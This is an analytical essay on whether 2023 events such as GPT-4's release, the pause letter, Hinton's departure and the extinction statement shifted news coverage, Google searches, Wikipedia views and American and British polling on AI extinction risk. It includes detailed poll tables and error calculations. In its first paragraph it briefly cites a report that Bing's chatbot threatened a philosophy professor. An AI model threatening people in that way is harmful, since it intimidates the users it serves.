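Even without a weekly count, a forum post shows that the mainstream press was running stories about catastrophic AI before the letter became news. *The Overton Window widens* (Akash, 2023) appeared on 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4's release and six days before the first press reports of the letter. (The Overton window is the range of opinions people can voice without seeming eccentric.) The post lists articles from *The New York Times*, *Time*, Vox, NBC and CNN. Vox had asked whether the world was racing towards AI catastrophe and had made a case for slowing AI down. *Time* had reported that Bing's chatbot threatened a philosophy professor, which suggests that the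 chatbot's release in February was already prompting stories about danger.

Ezra Klein's *New York Times* column of 12 March, published before GPT-4's release, cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that people would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. So neither GPT-4 nor the letter was necessary for a leading newspaper to discuss human extinction.

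*The Overton Window widens* shows that such stories existed but not how common they were. Its compiler spent about an hour looking for examples that would reassure people nervous about raising the subject. The list also includes a 2014 BBC report on Stephen Hawking's warning and a CNN article mainly about present harms such as racism and sexism.

Some stories that may seem in hindsight to result from the letter appeared before it reached the press. Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention has focused on long-term risks since the letter, and they name Klein, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yudkowsky as examples. Klein's column appeared 17 days before the letter reached the press, and Harari's article appeared five days before, on 24 March. Of the three, only Yudkowsky's essay fits the claim, and it came out on the same day as the first reports of the letter.

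The letter seems to have changed the kind of story published about AI risk more than it introduced the subject. Most earlier pieces were columns, interviews and features, which editors can run in any week. The letter, signed by famous people, gave news desks an event to report on a particular day. In the following days, *Widening Overton Window*, an open discussion thread, noted that major outlets had covered the letter and that a Fox News reporter had asked at a White House press conference what the president was doing about the existential risk from AI. It is unknown whether the letter raised the total number of risk stories for more than a few days.

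### What readers responded to

The best evidence for a jump after a single event concerns Hinton. Corzo (2023) wrote *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023* for NewsWhip, a company that measures how people react to news on social media. She reported on 1 June that the *New York Times* story about his departure had drawn over 88,000 engagements, more than any other article about AI that year, and had produced the biggest spike in public interest so far. NewsWhip counted more than 17 million engagements with articles about AI since January, against 15.8 million in all of 2022, which is about two and a half times as many per month.

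The *Times* story on Hinton's departure cannot have produced a very large spike by itself. AI articles drew 17 million engagements over five months, or about 113,000 a day, and the story drew fewer than that in its first month. Even if all of its engagements had come within 24 hours, they would not have doubled an average day's total. If the spike was much larger, the many other outlets that reported the departure must have supplied the rest.

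Corzo gives no engagement figures for GPT-4 or the pause letter. Her ranking implies that no single article about either drew as many engagements as the Hinton story, but all the articles about either one could together have drawn more. The other popular stories she mentions suggest that readers responded to celebrities at least as much as to danger. A Reuters report on Musk's plan for a rival to ChatGPT drew 61,000 engagements, and *Business Insider*'s story about the rapper Ice Cube calling AI music "demonic" drew nearly 30,000.

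Hinton's earlier warning offers a rough comparison. In a March Fox News story, which a reader added to the forum list, he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He was still working for Google. That story must have drawn less engagement than the one in May, which had the year's highest, although the danger he described was much the same. By May he had left his job and was expressing regret about his life's work, the *Times* had the story first, and the letter had made the subject more familiar. Any of these differences could explain the larger response, so the comparison supports only the claim that a similar warning became the year's biggest AI story when he gave up his job to make it, not that the warning itself moved the public.

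NewsWhip sells tools for tracking such spikes, so it has an interest in making them look important, and Corzo's post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. She does not explain how she defined a spike or how far this one exceeded the next highest. Engagement also measures attention rather than concern.

These figures reveal little about the effect of the extinction statement, which came out two days before the post. An article from 30 May had only two days to collect reactions, while the Hinton interview had a month. Journalists did take up the statement. Nerlich wrote that it had caused a stir, and on 7 June CJR's *Q&A* (2023) discussed AI as an "existential story" with John Mecklin. But the data from the 18 news sites end one day after its release, and Xian and colleagues, whose counts run through the summer, do not identify a spike for it, perhaps because of their search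 terms.

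## Which events moved web searches?

Engagement with a news story, such as the one about Hinton, depends partly on what editors and social media feeds show people, whereas someone who searches the web has already decided to find out more. Most of the evidence on searches in 2023 comes from Google Trends, a tool that charts interest in a search term over time, and its scores are easy to misread.

### How Google makes a Trends score

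According to Google's help pages, Google Trends takes a sample of searches and removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period. For each day or week, it divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. It then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100.

Suppose a term makes up 0.02 percent of all searches in its best week and 0.005 percent in another. The best week scores 100 and the other scores 100 × 0.005 / 0.02 = 25. The term's share of searches is four times as large in its best week, but the chart does not show how many people searched for it in either week.

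Now take a much rarer term that peaks at 0.00002 percent and has a share of 0.000005 percent in the other week.

| Term | Share in the quiet week | Share in the peak week | Scores on its own chart | Scores on a shared chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.005% | 0.02% | 25 and 100 | 25 and 100 |
| Rare | 0.000005% | 0.00002% | 25 and 100 | 0.025 and 0.1 |

Separate charts for "ChatGPT" and "AI extinction" can both peak at 100 even if people searched for one a thousand times as often as the other, because each chart is scaled to its own highest point. The peaks therefore don't show which subject drew more interest. On a shared chart, the rarer term would be a flat line at the bottom.

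Scores also change with the dates on the chart. According to Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, the highest point moves when the user picks a longer period or adds a second term. If the popular term reached 0.04 percent in a later year, its 2023 peak would drop from 100 to 50 on a chart covering both years.

Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect people's privacy, and these are most noticeable for rarely searched terms. It warns that a one-off spike in such a term may not reflect any real searches, and it shows the rarest terms as 0. A daily chart of "AI extinction" in early 2023 would be much less reliable than one of "ChatGPT".

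Charts that cover 30 days or more use universal time, so searches that Californians made on the evening of 28 March, when the pause letter may already have been circulating, count towards 29 March.

### ChatGPT, OpenAI and AI

AI Impacts had no absolute search numbers, so it compared AI terms with familiar ones. Its figures date from 23 February 2023, 19 days before GPT-4 came out. Since ChatGPT's launch, Americans had searched for it more than for Taylor Swift or Drake, but only about a third as often as for Wordle. Before the launch, they had usually searched for OpenAI less than for Blockbuster Video, which closed in 2014. Searches for OpenAI then rose about fifteenfold, to roughly the level of Samsung. For most of a decade, people worldwide had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. By February 2023, they searched for it about as often as for birds.

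Searches about AI alignment were far rarer. Over ten years, they had risen from the search volume of "digital scent technology" to that of "colonization of the moon".

These comparisons end too early to show GPT-4's effect, but they show that the rise in general interest was well under way before its release. They also fit the view that product launches drive searches for general terms. ChatGPT clearly increased searches for OpenAI and, as far as AI Impacts could tell, for AI as a whole, but it had no clear effect on searches about alignment. This suggests that a popular release is not enough by itself to make people search for the dangers of AI.

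That is only weak evidence that the releases didn't move searches, because AI Impacts had less than three months of data after the launch and "alignment" is a specialist term. A worried member of the public would be more likely to ask whether AI could take over the world.

### Searches about extinction

The most detailed published analysis of searches for AI risk dates from late 2023. Its author, who worked in AI governance, wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. The analysis used Google search scores from 1 January 2022 for existential risk from AI, AI in general and 14 topics related to present harms. These topics were four issues, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, five researchers and campaigners, including Bender, and five organisations.

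Interest in extinction risk rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and then fell back towards its average, while interest in several present harms kept rising. Searches for AI ethics were higher by 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of how much a series usually fluctuates) in the months after the spring wave than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the wave. Searches for copyright were higher by 1.3 standard deviations, but they are a poor indicator because most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI.

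The analysis attributes the rise in interest in extinction largely to GPT-4 and to four later events: the pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. This is the author's judgement, because the statistical model doesn't include any of the events and so could not show that GPT-4 mattered more than the letter, or that either mattered at all. The author also dates the letter to 22 March, a week before the press reported it.

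The model was built for a different question, but its structure matters for this one. In linear form it is

$$A_t = u_t, \qquad X_t = aA_t + v_t, \qquad Y_t = bX_t + cA_t + w_t$$

Here A is interest in AI generally, X is interest in extinction risk and Y is interest in one of the 14 topics. The terms u, v and w stand for everything else that affects each series, and the model assumes they are independent. The goal is to estimate b, the effect of interest in extinction risk on interest in the other topic. Roughly, this means comparing periods when people were equally interested in AI but not equally interested in extinction risk.

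For ten of the 14 topics, the author could not distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those for AI ethics fell slightly. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. The author called these effects relatively weak, and said the evidence was relatively weak too, because causes missing from the model probably affect several series at once.

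This model is probably unsuited to dividing the credit among the events. GPT-4 would enter through u, since it made people curious about AI, and the pause letter through v, since it made them think about danger. But the letter probably also increased general interest in AI, which the model does not allow a warning to do. The letter's main demand named GPT-4, and some readers must have looked it up. An analyst who held general interest constant would subtract those searches from the letter's effect and credit them to GPT-4.

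Another figure sometimes quoted for the effect of the pause letter is a 614 percent rise in searches for "is ChatGPT safe" around that time. It is unverified, and the data behind it do not seem to be public. It may come from Google Trends scores, since a rise from 14 to 100, or from 7 to 50, is 614 percent after rounding. If so, searches rose about sevenfold, but the phrase may have been rare to begin with. The question is also ambiguous, since someone who asks it may be thinking about privacy, such as whether to give a chatbot their phone number.

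Daily scores for "AI extinction", "AI safety" and "Geoffrey Hinton" would be a better test, but no published analysis seems to report them. Hinton's name would be the most useful, because few people outside the field had a reason to look him up before May. Even so, a jump in searches for him on 1 May would not show that people went on to read about extinction.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia counts actual views, so its figures avoid the scaling problem. Axios' *ChatGPT was Wikipedia's most viewed article of 2023* (2023) reports that the English ChatGPT article had drawn 49.5 million views by early December. In the first half of the year, it drew between 100,000 and 400,000 views nearly every day, so neither GPT-4 nor any of the warnings can have pushed daily views above 400,000 for more than a few days in that period.

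Volunteers, most of whom use pseudonyms, also publish weekly lists of the most-read articles, with jokes and commentary. The table shows the counts from these lists for the ChatGPT article.

| Week (2023) | Views | Change on the previous week | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 April | 1,720,995 | | |
| 23–29 April | 2,150,517 | +25% | |
| 30 April–6 May | 1,683,770 | −22% | Hinton's departure, White House meeting |
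| 7–13 May | 1,759,107 | +4% | |
| 14–20 May | 1,575,194 | −10% | Altman's testimony |
| 21–27 May | 1,506,373 | −4% | |
| 28 May–3 June | 1,354,094 | −10% | Extinction statement |
| 4–10 June | 1,635,172 | +21% | |
| 11–17 June | 1,777,074 | +9% | European Parliament vote |
| 18–24 June | under 1,377,230 | at least −23% | |

The largest rise came in the last full week of April, when none of the famous events took place. Views of the article rose from 1.72 million the week before (Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and SSSB, 2023, *Top 25 Report/April 16 to 22, 2023*) to the highest figure in the table. They then fell by more than a fifth in the week of Hinton's departure. Views in the week of the extinction statement were lower than in any earlier week shown, although the statement came out on the Tuesday, early enough to affect five days of views.

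A short jump might not be visible in these totals. If the news about Hinton had doubled the article's traffic for a single day, it would have added about 240,000 views, less than the 430,000 by which the count rose in a week without any such news. The table therefore rules out a large and lasting effect on interest in ChatGPT, but not a small or brief one. It starts a month after GPT-4's release, so it can't show whether the release or the pause letter had an effect.

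The ChatGPT article is also a poor measure of interest in extinction. Views of Hinton's own article would be a better one, and the weekly top-ten lists at least set an upper limit on them. *Coronation, chatbot, celebs* (Igordebraga, TheJoeBro64 and colleagues, 2023) covers the week of his departure. Hinton was not in the top ten, so his article had at most 928,040 views, the total for the tenth most-read article, on King George III. The article on the singer Gordon Lightfoot, who had died that week, had 1.12 million.

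No article about the risks of AI was among Wikipedia's ten most-viewed in the week of the extinction statement, although it took only 587,101 views to reach that list. *Are you afraid of spiders?* (Igordebraga, Spinixster and colleagues, 2023) lists mostly films, television series and celebrities for that week. Hundreds of thousands of people may still have looked up Hinton or existential risk, which would have been a very large rise for subjects that had been obscure. Wikipedia's daily view counts for every article could be used to check this.

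The lists also show how a sudden event affects page views. Tina Turner's article drew 6.43 million views in the week she died and 1.03 million the week after. The lists contain some errors. *Celebs, controversies and a chatbot in the public eye* (Igordebraga, SSSB and Max BuddyRoo, 2023) gives the same number, 1,568,016, for a film one week and an actor the next. A later list gives one week as 4 to 11 June and starts the next on the 11th. Neither error affects the direction of the changes in the table.

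### How easily a cause turns up

The volunteers also tried to explain why people kept reading about ChatGPT. For the week of Hinton's departure they suggested the Hollywood writers' strike, and for a week in mid-May they suggested a Google feature that drafts email replies. They never mentioned Hinton or the extinction statement. Someone writing a history of AI risk would probably have picked those two, and the counts alone would not have shown which explanation was right.

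Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" also jumped in the summer of 2025, and the cause is unexplained. A forum reader suggested an EU consultation, but its dates did not fit, and the reader admitted to not being sure what a "targeted stakeholder consultation" was.

The explanation was attractive because it had the right subject and roughly the right timing. But every day between 1 May and 14 June 2023 was within a week of a prominent event in AI, so a jump in searches on any of those days could have been credited to the nearest event.

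A fault in the data can also produce a jump. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes an episode one October in which Google Trends showed simultaneous surges of the same shape for unrelated terms, from consumer brands to new technologies. TickerTrends sells data on search trends and was advertising its own correction, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the problem is easy to check for. Before crediting a jump in searches for "AI safety" to an open letter, an analyst can chart a few unrelated terms, such as a shoe brand, over the same dates. If those searches jumped on the same day, a data fault is a more likely cause than the letter.

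## Did public opinion move with the events?

Polls measure concern rather than attention, and a single poll shows only how concerned people were at one time. To show that GPT-4 or Hinton's departure raised concern, a pollster must have asked the same question in the same words before and after it, and few had. By September 2023, AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) had gathered about 28 high-quality American surveys on AI from that year alone, but most such surveys are snapshots, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out.

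### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pollsters asked five useful questions at least once before GPT-4's release. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that artificially intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence (Monmouth University, 2023). Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) compares the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and August 2023. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) does the same for the belief that today's AI is safe and secure.

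The other two concern human extinction. In Britain, the polling company YouGov (2023) shows people a list of threats and lets them choose up to three as the most likely causes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asks Americans to write down three possible causes without seeing a list, and reports the results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

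Three more questions go back only to April 2023. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race and whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects.

| Question | Pollster | Earlier wave | Later wave | Change (points) | Famous events in between |
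|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about AI as a risk to human existence | Monmouth University, US | 44% (2015) | 55% (January 2023) | +11 | None |
| AI named as a cause of extinction, without a list | Existential Risk Observatory, US | 7% (December 2022) | 12% (April 2023) | +5 | GPT-4, pause letter |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, US | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (31 July–6 August 2023) | +14 | All four |
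| Today's AI is safe and secure | MITRE, US | 48% (November 2022) | 39% (July 2023) | −9 | All four |
| AI chosen from a list as a likely cause of extinction | YouGov, Britain | 7% (early 2022) | 17% (31 May–1 June 2023) | +10 | All four |
| Support a six-month pause | YouGov, US | 57% (7–11 April 2023) | 56% (1–5 June 2023) | −1 | Hinton, extinction statement |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life | Rethink Priorities, US | 28% (April 2023) | 32% (2–3 June 2023) | +4 | Hinton, extinction statement |
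| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, US | 46% (3 April 2023) | 43% (20 November 2023) | −3 | Hinton, extinction statement |

YouGov's *Robot intelligence*, another long series, is less useful here. Since January 2021, YouGov has asked Americans twice a year whether robots will ever become more intelligent than people. The answers show what people expect of machines, not whether they fear them. The waves are also too far apart to separate the effects of four events that fell within 11 weeks.

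### Concern before GPT-4

Worry about AI as a threat to human existence had risen by 11 percentage points before GPT-4 came out. The second Monmouth wave, which AI Impacts lists as a telephone survey of 805 people, ended about six weeks before the release. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

Two survey waves eight years apart cannot show when the rise took place. In January 2023, ChatGPT had been out for two months and 60 percent of respondents had heard of it or something similar, so it may have caused the whole rise. Worry may instead have grown gradually over years that included the Asilomar principles and Musk's early warnings. If so, those warnings affected the public more than the lack of uproar at the time suggests.

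Opinion changed only on the gravest question. Nearly three quarters of Americans thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, and 56 percent thought they would hurt the quality of life, but Monmouth University described these results as basically the same as eight years earlier.

### From the winter to the summer

The largest change in the table is Pew's, and it is also the hardest to attribute to a single event. The Bing chatbot, GPT-4, the letter, Hinton's interview, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement all came in the roughly eight months between its two waves. The figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) show increases of 13 to 16 points in every age group. The national figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every wave up to June 2026.

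Pew's surveys suggest that concern did not rise only because more people were hearing a lot about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose by 7 points, to 33 percent. But these people were less concerned than those who had heard a little, both in December 2022 (31 against 39 percent) and in August 2023 (47 against 58 percent). If people had only moved from hearing a little to hearing a lot, and concern within each group had stayed the same, overall concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. What people heard, or how they interpreted it, must also have changed. This check is rough because the two groups did not contain the same people in both waves.

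MITRE's results are consistent with Pew's. MITRE (2023) dates its first survey to 3–7 November 2022, which makes it the only American baseline in the table from the weeks just before ChatGPT's release. Each wave had about 2,050 respondents, so the 9-point fall is three times the margin of error on the change. By July, 54 percent were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its benefits, according to Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* (2023). Pew's figure a few weeks later was close, at 52 percent.

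The later round of British interviews on extinction was better timed, taking place on 31 May and 1 June, the two days after the extinction statement (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). The share choosing robots or AI as a possible cause of human extinction had risen to 17 percent, and support for government contingency plans against them had risen by 20 points to 64 percent. But the share who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed between 9 and 11 percent.

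The poll cannot show whether the statement caused the rise, because the previous wave was more than a year old and its date is uncertain. YouGov dates the earlier figure of 7 percent to February 2022, but YouGov (2022) has a table from 21–23 January with the same figure. These were probably separate waves. In the January table 43 percent chose nuclear war, against 55 percent in 2023, yet the later article calls AI the only threat that had gained in 15 months. A wave taken just after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 would explain both the February date and that claim. It would also mean that answers to this question can jump by 12 points within weeks of alarming news. The rise could therefore have been a jump on 31 May 2023, a jump in March, or a slow climb from the previous December.

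Only one survey series in the table has both a wave from before GPT-4 and one between the letter and Hinton's departure. The share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction without being shown a list rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, and had reached 15 percent a year later. Taken at face value, the share rose more in the four months around GPT-4 and the letter than in the next twelve, which included Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. But each wave had only about 300 respondents, so 7 and 12 percent represent roughly 21 and 36 people. The margin of error is almost 5 points for the first change and more than 5 for the later change of 3 points. The Existential Risk Observatory, which ran the surveys, calls its method rough and reports that some participants did not take all the questions seriously. It recruited participants through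 Prolific, an online platform for survey volunteers, who may well have encountered ChatGPT earlier than most people.

### From April to June

The pause question should be the clearest test of how Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement affected opinion. YouGov asked it in April, before both, and YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) reports responses to the same wording from 1–5 June. Support went from 57 to 56 percent, and opposition from 22 to 20 percent. In both polls the question followed others about extinction, so respondents had been thinking about similar things.

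The weakness of the test is the size of the April sample. YouGov had divided its 1,000 respondents at random among three wordings, so only about 333 of them saw this one. About 2,000 people saw it in June. The margin of error on the change, at the usual 95 percent level, is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{333} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{2000}} \approx 0.057$$

or about 6 points. The true figure is a little larger. Pollsters weight their answers so that the sample matches the population, which costs some precision, and YouGov gives a margin of 2.6 points for the June poll where the simple formula gives 2.2. If the April sample lost as much, the margin on the change is nearly 7 points. A fall in support of almost 8 points or a rise of almost 6 would both be consistent with the data. Had support really risen by 7 points, a comparison of this size would have detected it only about half the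 time. With all 1,000 April respondents on the plain wording, the margin would have been 4 or 5 points.

Polls with identical wording can also differ for reasons other than sampling error. On 3 April, 69 percent of Americans supported a pause when YouGov's question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears. Four to eight days later, support was 61 percent with the same wording, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. Perhaps the letter's first impression was wearing off. But YouGov had also rebuilt the questionnaire. The first poll asked about the pause directly after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the second asked about it after a list of nine ways humanity might end. Moving a question can apparently shift answers by as much as any of the spring's events probably did.

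Two larger surveys gave a similar result for everyday worry. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans in April (its report gives both the 14th and the 21st) and 2,407 on 2 and 3 June (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The share who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 percent. To compare all the answers at once, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, counting ties as half. The result was 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if nothing had changed. They concluded that any change was small and possibly zero.

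These two comparisons cover the month when the story of Hinton's departure became the year's most shared article about AI. Attention rose sharply that month, but support for a pause and everyday worry barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that the May endorsements quickly frightened the general public. However, neither question was about extinction, and people may need more than three days to react to a one-sentence statement.

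If Pew's question behaved like these, most of its 14-point rise came either before mid-April, when ChatGPT, Bing, GPT-4 and the pause letter were in the news, or in June and July. The earlier period seems more likely because more happened then. But Pew's question may have behaved differently, since people may become more concerned than excited without wanting a pause or losing sleep.

### The end of the human race

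The question about AI ending the human race is closest to what the extinction statement was about, and YouGov has asked it most often.

| Date | Adults asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
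| March 2025 | | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The series starts 20 days after GPT-4's release and five days after the press reported the letter, so it has no baseline for either. It shows only that nearly half of Americans professed concern by the start of April. Some or most of them might have done so a year earlier, given that Monmouth recorded 44 percent on a related question in 2015.

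The two April polls found the same total, which is reassuring because critics had complained that the first told respondents about a letter warning of profound risks before asking for their own view. In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction in general first, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, and left the pause until later. It put the question about concern only to people who did not think it impossible for AI to end humanity.

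Concern was no higher after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. YouGov (2023) recorded 43 percent in November, 3 points lower than in April, a fall barely larger than its margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The share choosing the fourth of the five answers, presumably "not at all concerned", rose more clearly, from 17 percent in April to 23 percent. If the May warnings had raised concern permanently, it should have been higher in November than in April. These figures would not show a brief rise in May and June that had faded by the autumn.

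Answers to the question can change between waves. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports that concern in the late-2024 wave was 7 points lower than a year before, with a margin of error of about 4 points. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025, which is only just outside the likely error for samples of about 1,100. By mid-2025, concern about AI ending humanity had returned to its November 2023 level and was no higher than in April 2023. Another YouGov poll found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so its result is not part of the same series.

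In the April data, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 percent of those who never used them. Releases could have contributed to this gap if trying the products made people worry, but age could also account for much of it. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30 percent of those over 65, and younger people probably use the tools more. The younger group was also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and alien invasion.

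### Why the other polls do not make a trend

*Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) reports the Reuters/Ipsos poll behind the 61 percent figure that the Center for AI Safety cited. The poll surveyed 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May, with a margin of error of 2 points. It began eight days after the news about Hinton and ended the day before Altman's testimony. Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, adds that 22 percent disagreed. He called the result unsurprising given the volume of warnings, and named the letter, Hinton and Altman. He may be right, but Ipsos had no earlier figure for the same question to compare it with.

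Other pollsters' results cannot fill that gap, because their questions differ too much to show a trend. Monmouth found 55 percent worried in January, YouGov found 46 percent concerned in April, and Ipsos found 61 percent in May who agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. The changes between these figures are not good evidence that GPT-4 and the pause letter calmed Americans or that Hinton alarmed them. A person can agree that AI could threaten civilisation without being worried about it. Monmouth also interviewed by telephone, while the others polled online. Rethink Priorities observed that when people say how "concerned about the possibility" they are, they may be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

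Differences between surveys could explain why support for regulating AI appeared to fall after ChatGPT and recover after GPT-4. MITRE found 82 percent in favour in November 2022, Monmouth 55 percent in January 2023 and Rethink Priorities 70 percent in April. MITRE asked about regulation in general, while the other two asked, in very similar words, about a federal agency like the one that approves drugs. Their 15-point difference is the strongest apparent evidence in these polls that GPT-4 and the letter changed minds. But the same two pollsters also asked whether AI would do more good than harm, and the share expecting more good was 9 percent in January and 48 percent in April. A month of warnings is unlikely to have made Americans that much more optimistic. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options, and Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have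 brought hostile robots to mind. If such differences could produce a 39-point gap on that question, they could also produce the 15-point gap on regulation.

Two questions about "concern" can rank age groups in opposite orders. In Pew's 2023 survey, 61 percent of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42 percent of those under 30. On YouGov's question about the end of the human race, younger people were twice as concerned as older people. A chart that switched between these questions partway through would therefore mix the concerns of different age groups.

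The best calibration comes from early June, when two pollsters put the text of the extinction statement to Americans in the same week.

| | Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | YouGov, 1–5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,407 | 2,000 |
| Agree | 59% | 55% |
| Disagree | 26% | 18% |
| Neither, or not sure | 12% neutral | 27% not sure |

The YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls asked about the same statement on overlapping dates, yet disagreement differed by 8 points. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, and many people who were unsure in the YouGov poll would presumably have had to choose differently there. A gap of that size between two pollsters is therefore not evidence that opinion has moved. Majority agreement also does not show that the statement persuaded anyone, because neither organisation could have asked about it before it existed.

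Numerical answers are even less reliable. When Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26 percent, the median 15 percent and the most common about 1 percent. According to AI Impacts, another survey found a median of 1 percent. In April, Rethink Priorities had used verbal categories instead, and 9 percent of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The two scales can't be converted into each other, so these results don't show whether the public was more fearful in June than in April.

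### Worried when asked

Most of these polls measure concern, but people can be very concerned about a subject with low salience, meaning one they rarely bring up unprompted. AI Impacts, citing Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, reported that under 1 percent of Americans considered AI the most important political issue in 2023. That year, about half told pollsters they were more concerned than excited about AI.

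When pollsters asked about extinction, AI ranked behind several other threats. In YouGov's second April poll, two thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many were concerned about a world war doing so. Pandemics (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent) also ranked ahead of AI (46 percent). Only 43 percent had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, before the poll named any causes. Anyone concerned about extinction by AI should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming a specific cause must have prompted some of the concern. When Rethink Priorities made people choose the single likeliest cause, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. In Britain, where the share picking AI had more than doubled, YouGov found that 17 percent thought first of apocalypse when they heard about AI, while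 52 percent thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

Salience, the share of people who name AI as the most important problem, would be the best measure of whether alarm had spread through the public, because people don't name a problem just to please an interviewer. But when so few people name AI, salience is almost useless for comparing events. If the share is 0.5 percent, a poll of 1,000 will include about five of them, and an event that doubled the share would add about five more, which is well within the range of chance. Gallup's figure rules out alarm so widespread in 2023 that AI competed with inflation or immigration for first place. However, GPT-4, the letter or Hinton's warnings could each have doubled the number of people who put AI first without any ordinary poll detecting it.

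## Do expert warnings change minds when tested directly?

Two polls taken weeks apart can differ because of anything that happened in between. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly splitting people into two groups, showing a warning to only one, and asking both the same questions on the same day. Both groups have lived through the same news, so any difference in their answers comes from the warning or from chance differences between the groups, which tend to be smaller when more people take part.

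### The pause question with and without the letter

YouGov's second April 2023 poll, with its three randomly assigned wordings of the pause question, was such a test.

| What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pause | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The leaders, their fears and critics who thought the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

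Mentioning the technology leaders raised support by 4 points. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on that difference is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{333} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{333}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 points. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 11 or 12. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect, but its data are equally consistent with a substantial one. To detect a real 4-point effect four times out of five, it would have needed about 2,350 people per wording, seven times as many as it had.

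The people who saw the plain wording answered soon after the letter had been in the news, so the 57 percent may include some whom the letter had already persuaded. The test therefore measures the effect of a reminder when people answer, not the letter's effect on opinion. The longer wordings also combined the leaders' standing with their reasons for worry, so even a clear difference would not have shown which mattered.

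Later that month, a Rethink Priorities poll question mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added the opposing view of others, and found 51 percent support. Its researchers suggested that the more neutral framing might explain the lower figure. But this was a separate poll with a different sample, and 20 percent of its respondents took a neutral position, so the gap is weak evidence of the endorsers' influence.

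### Before and after a warning

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven real news articles and videos on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Before and after reading or watching, participants ranked three events that might cause human extinction, estimated the probability that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average probability (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
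|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky's essay | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, on the six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, the White House's response to concerns about AI | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about 4 | 1.3 |
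| Fox News article, Hinton on AI possibly wiping out humanity | about 4 | 0.9 |

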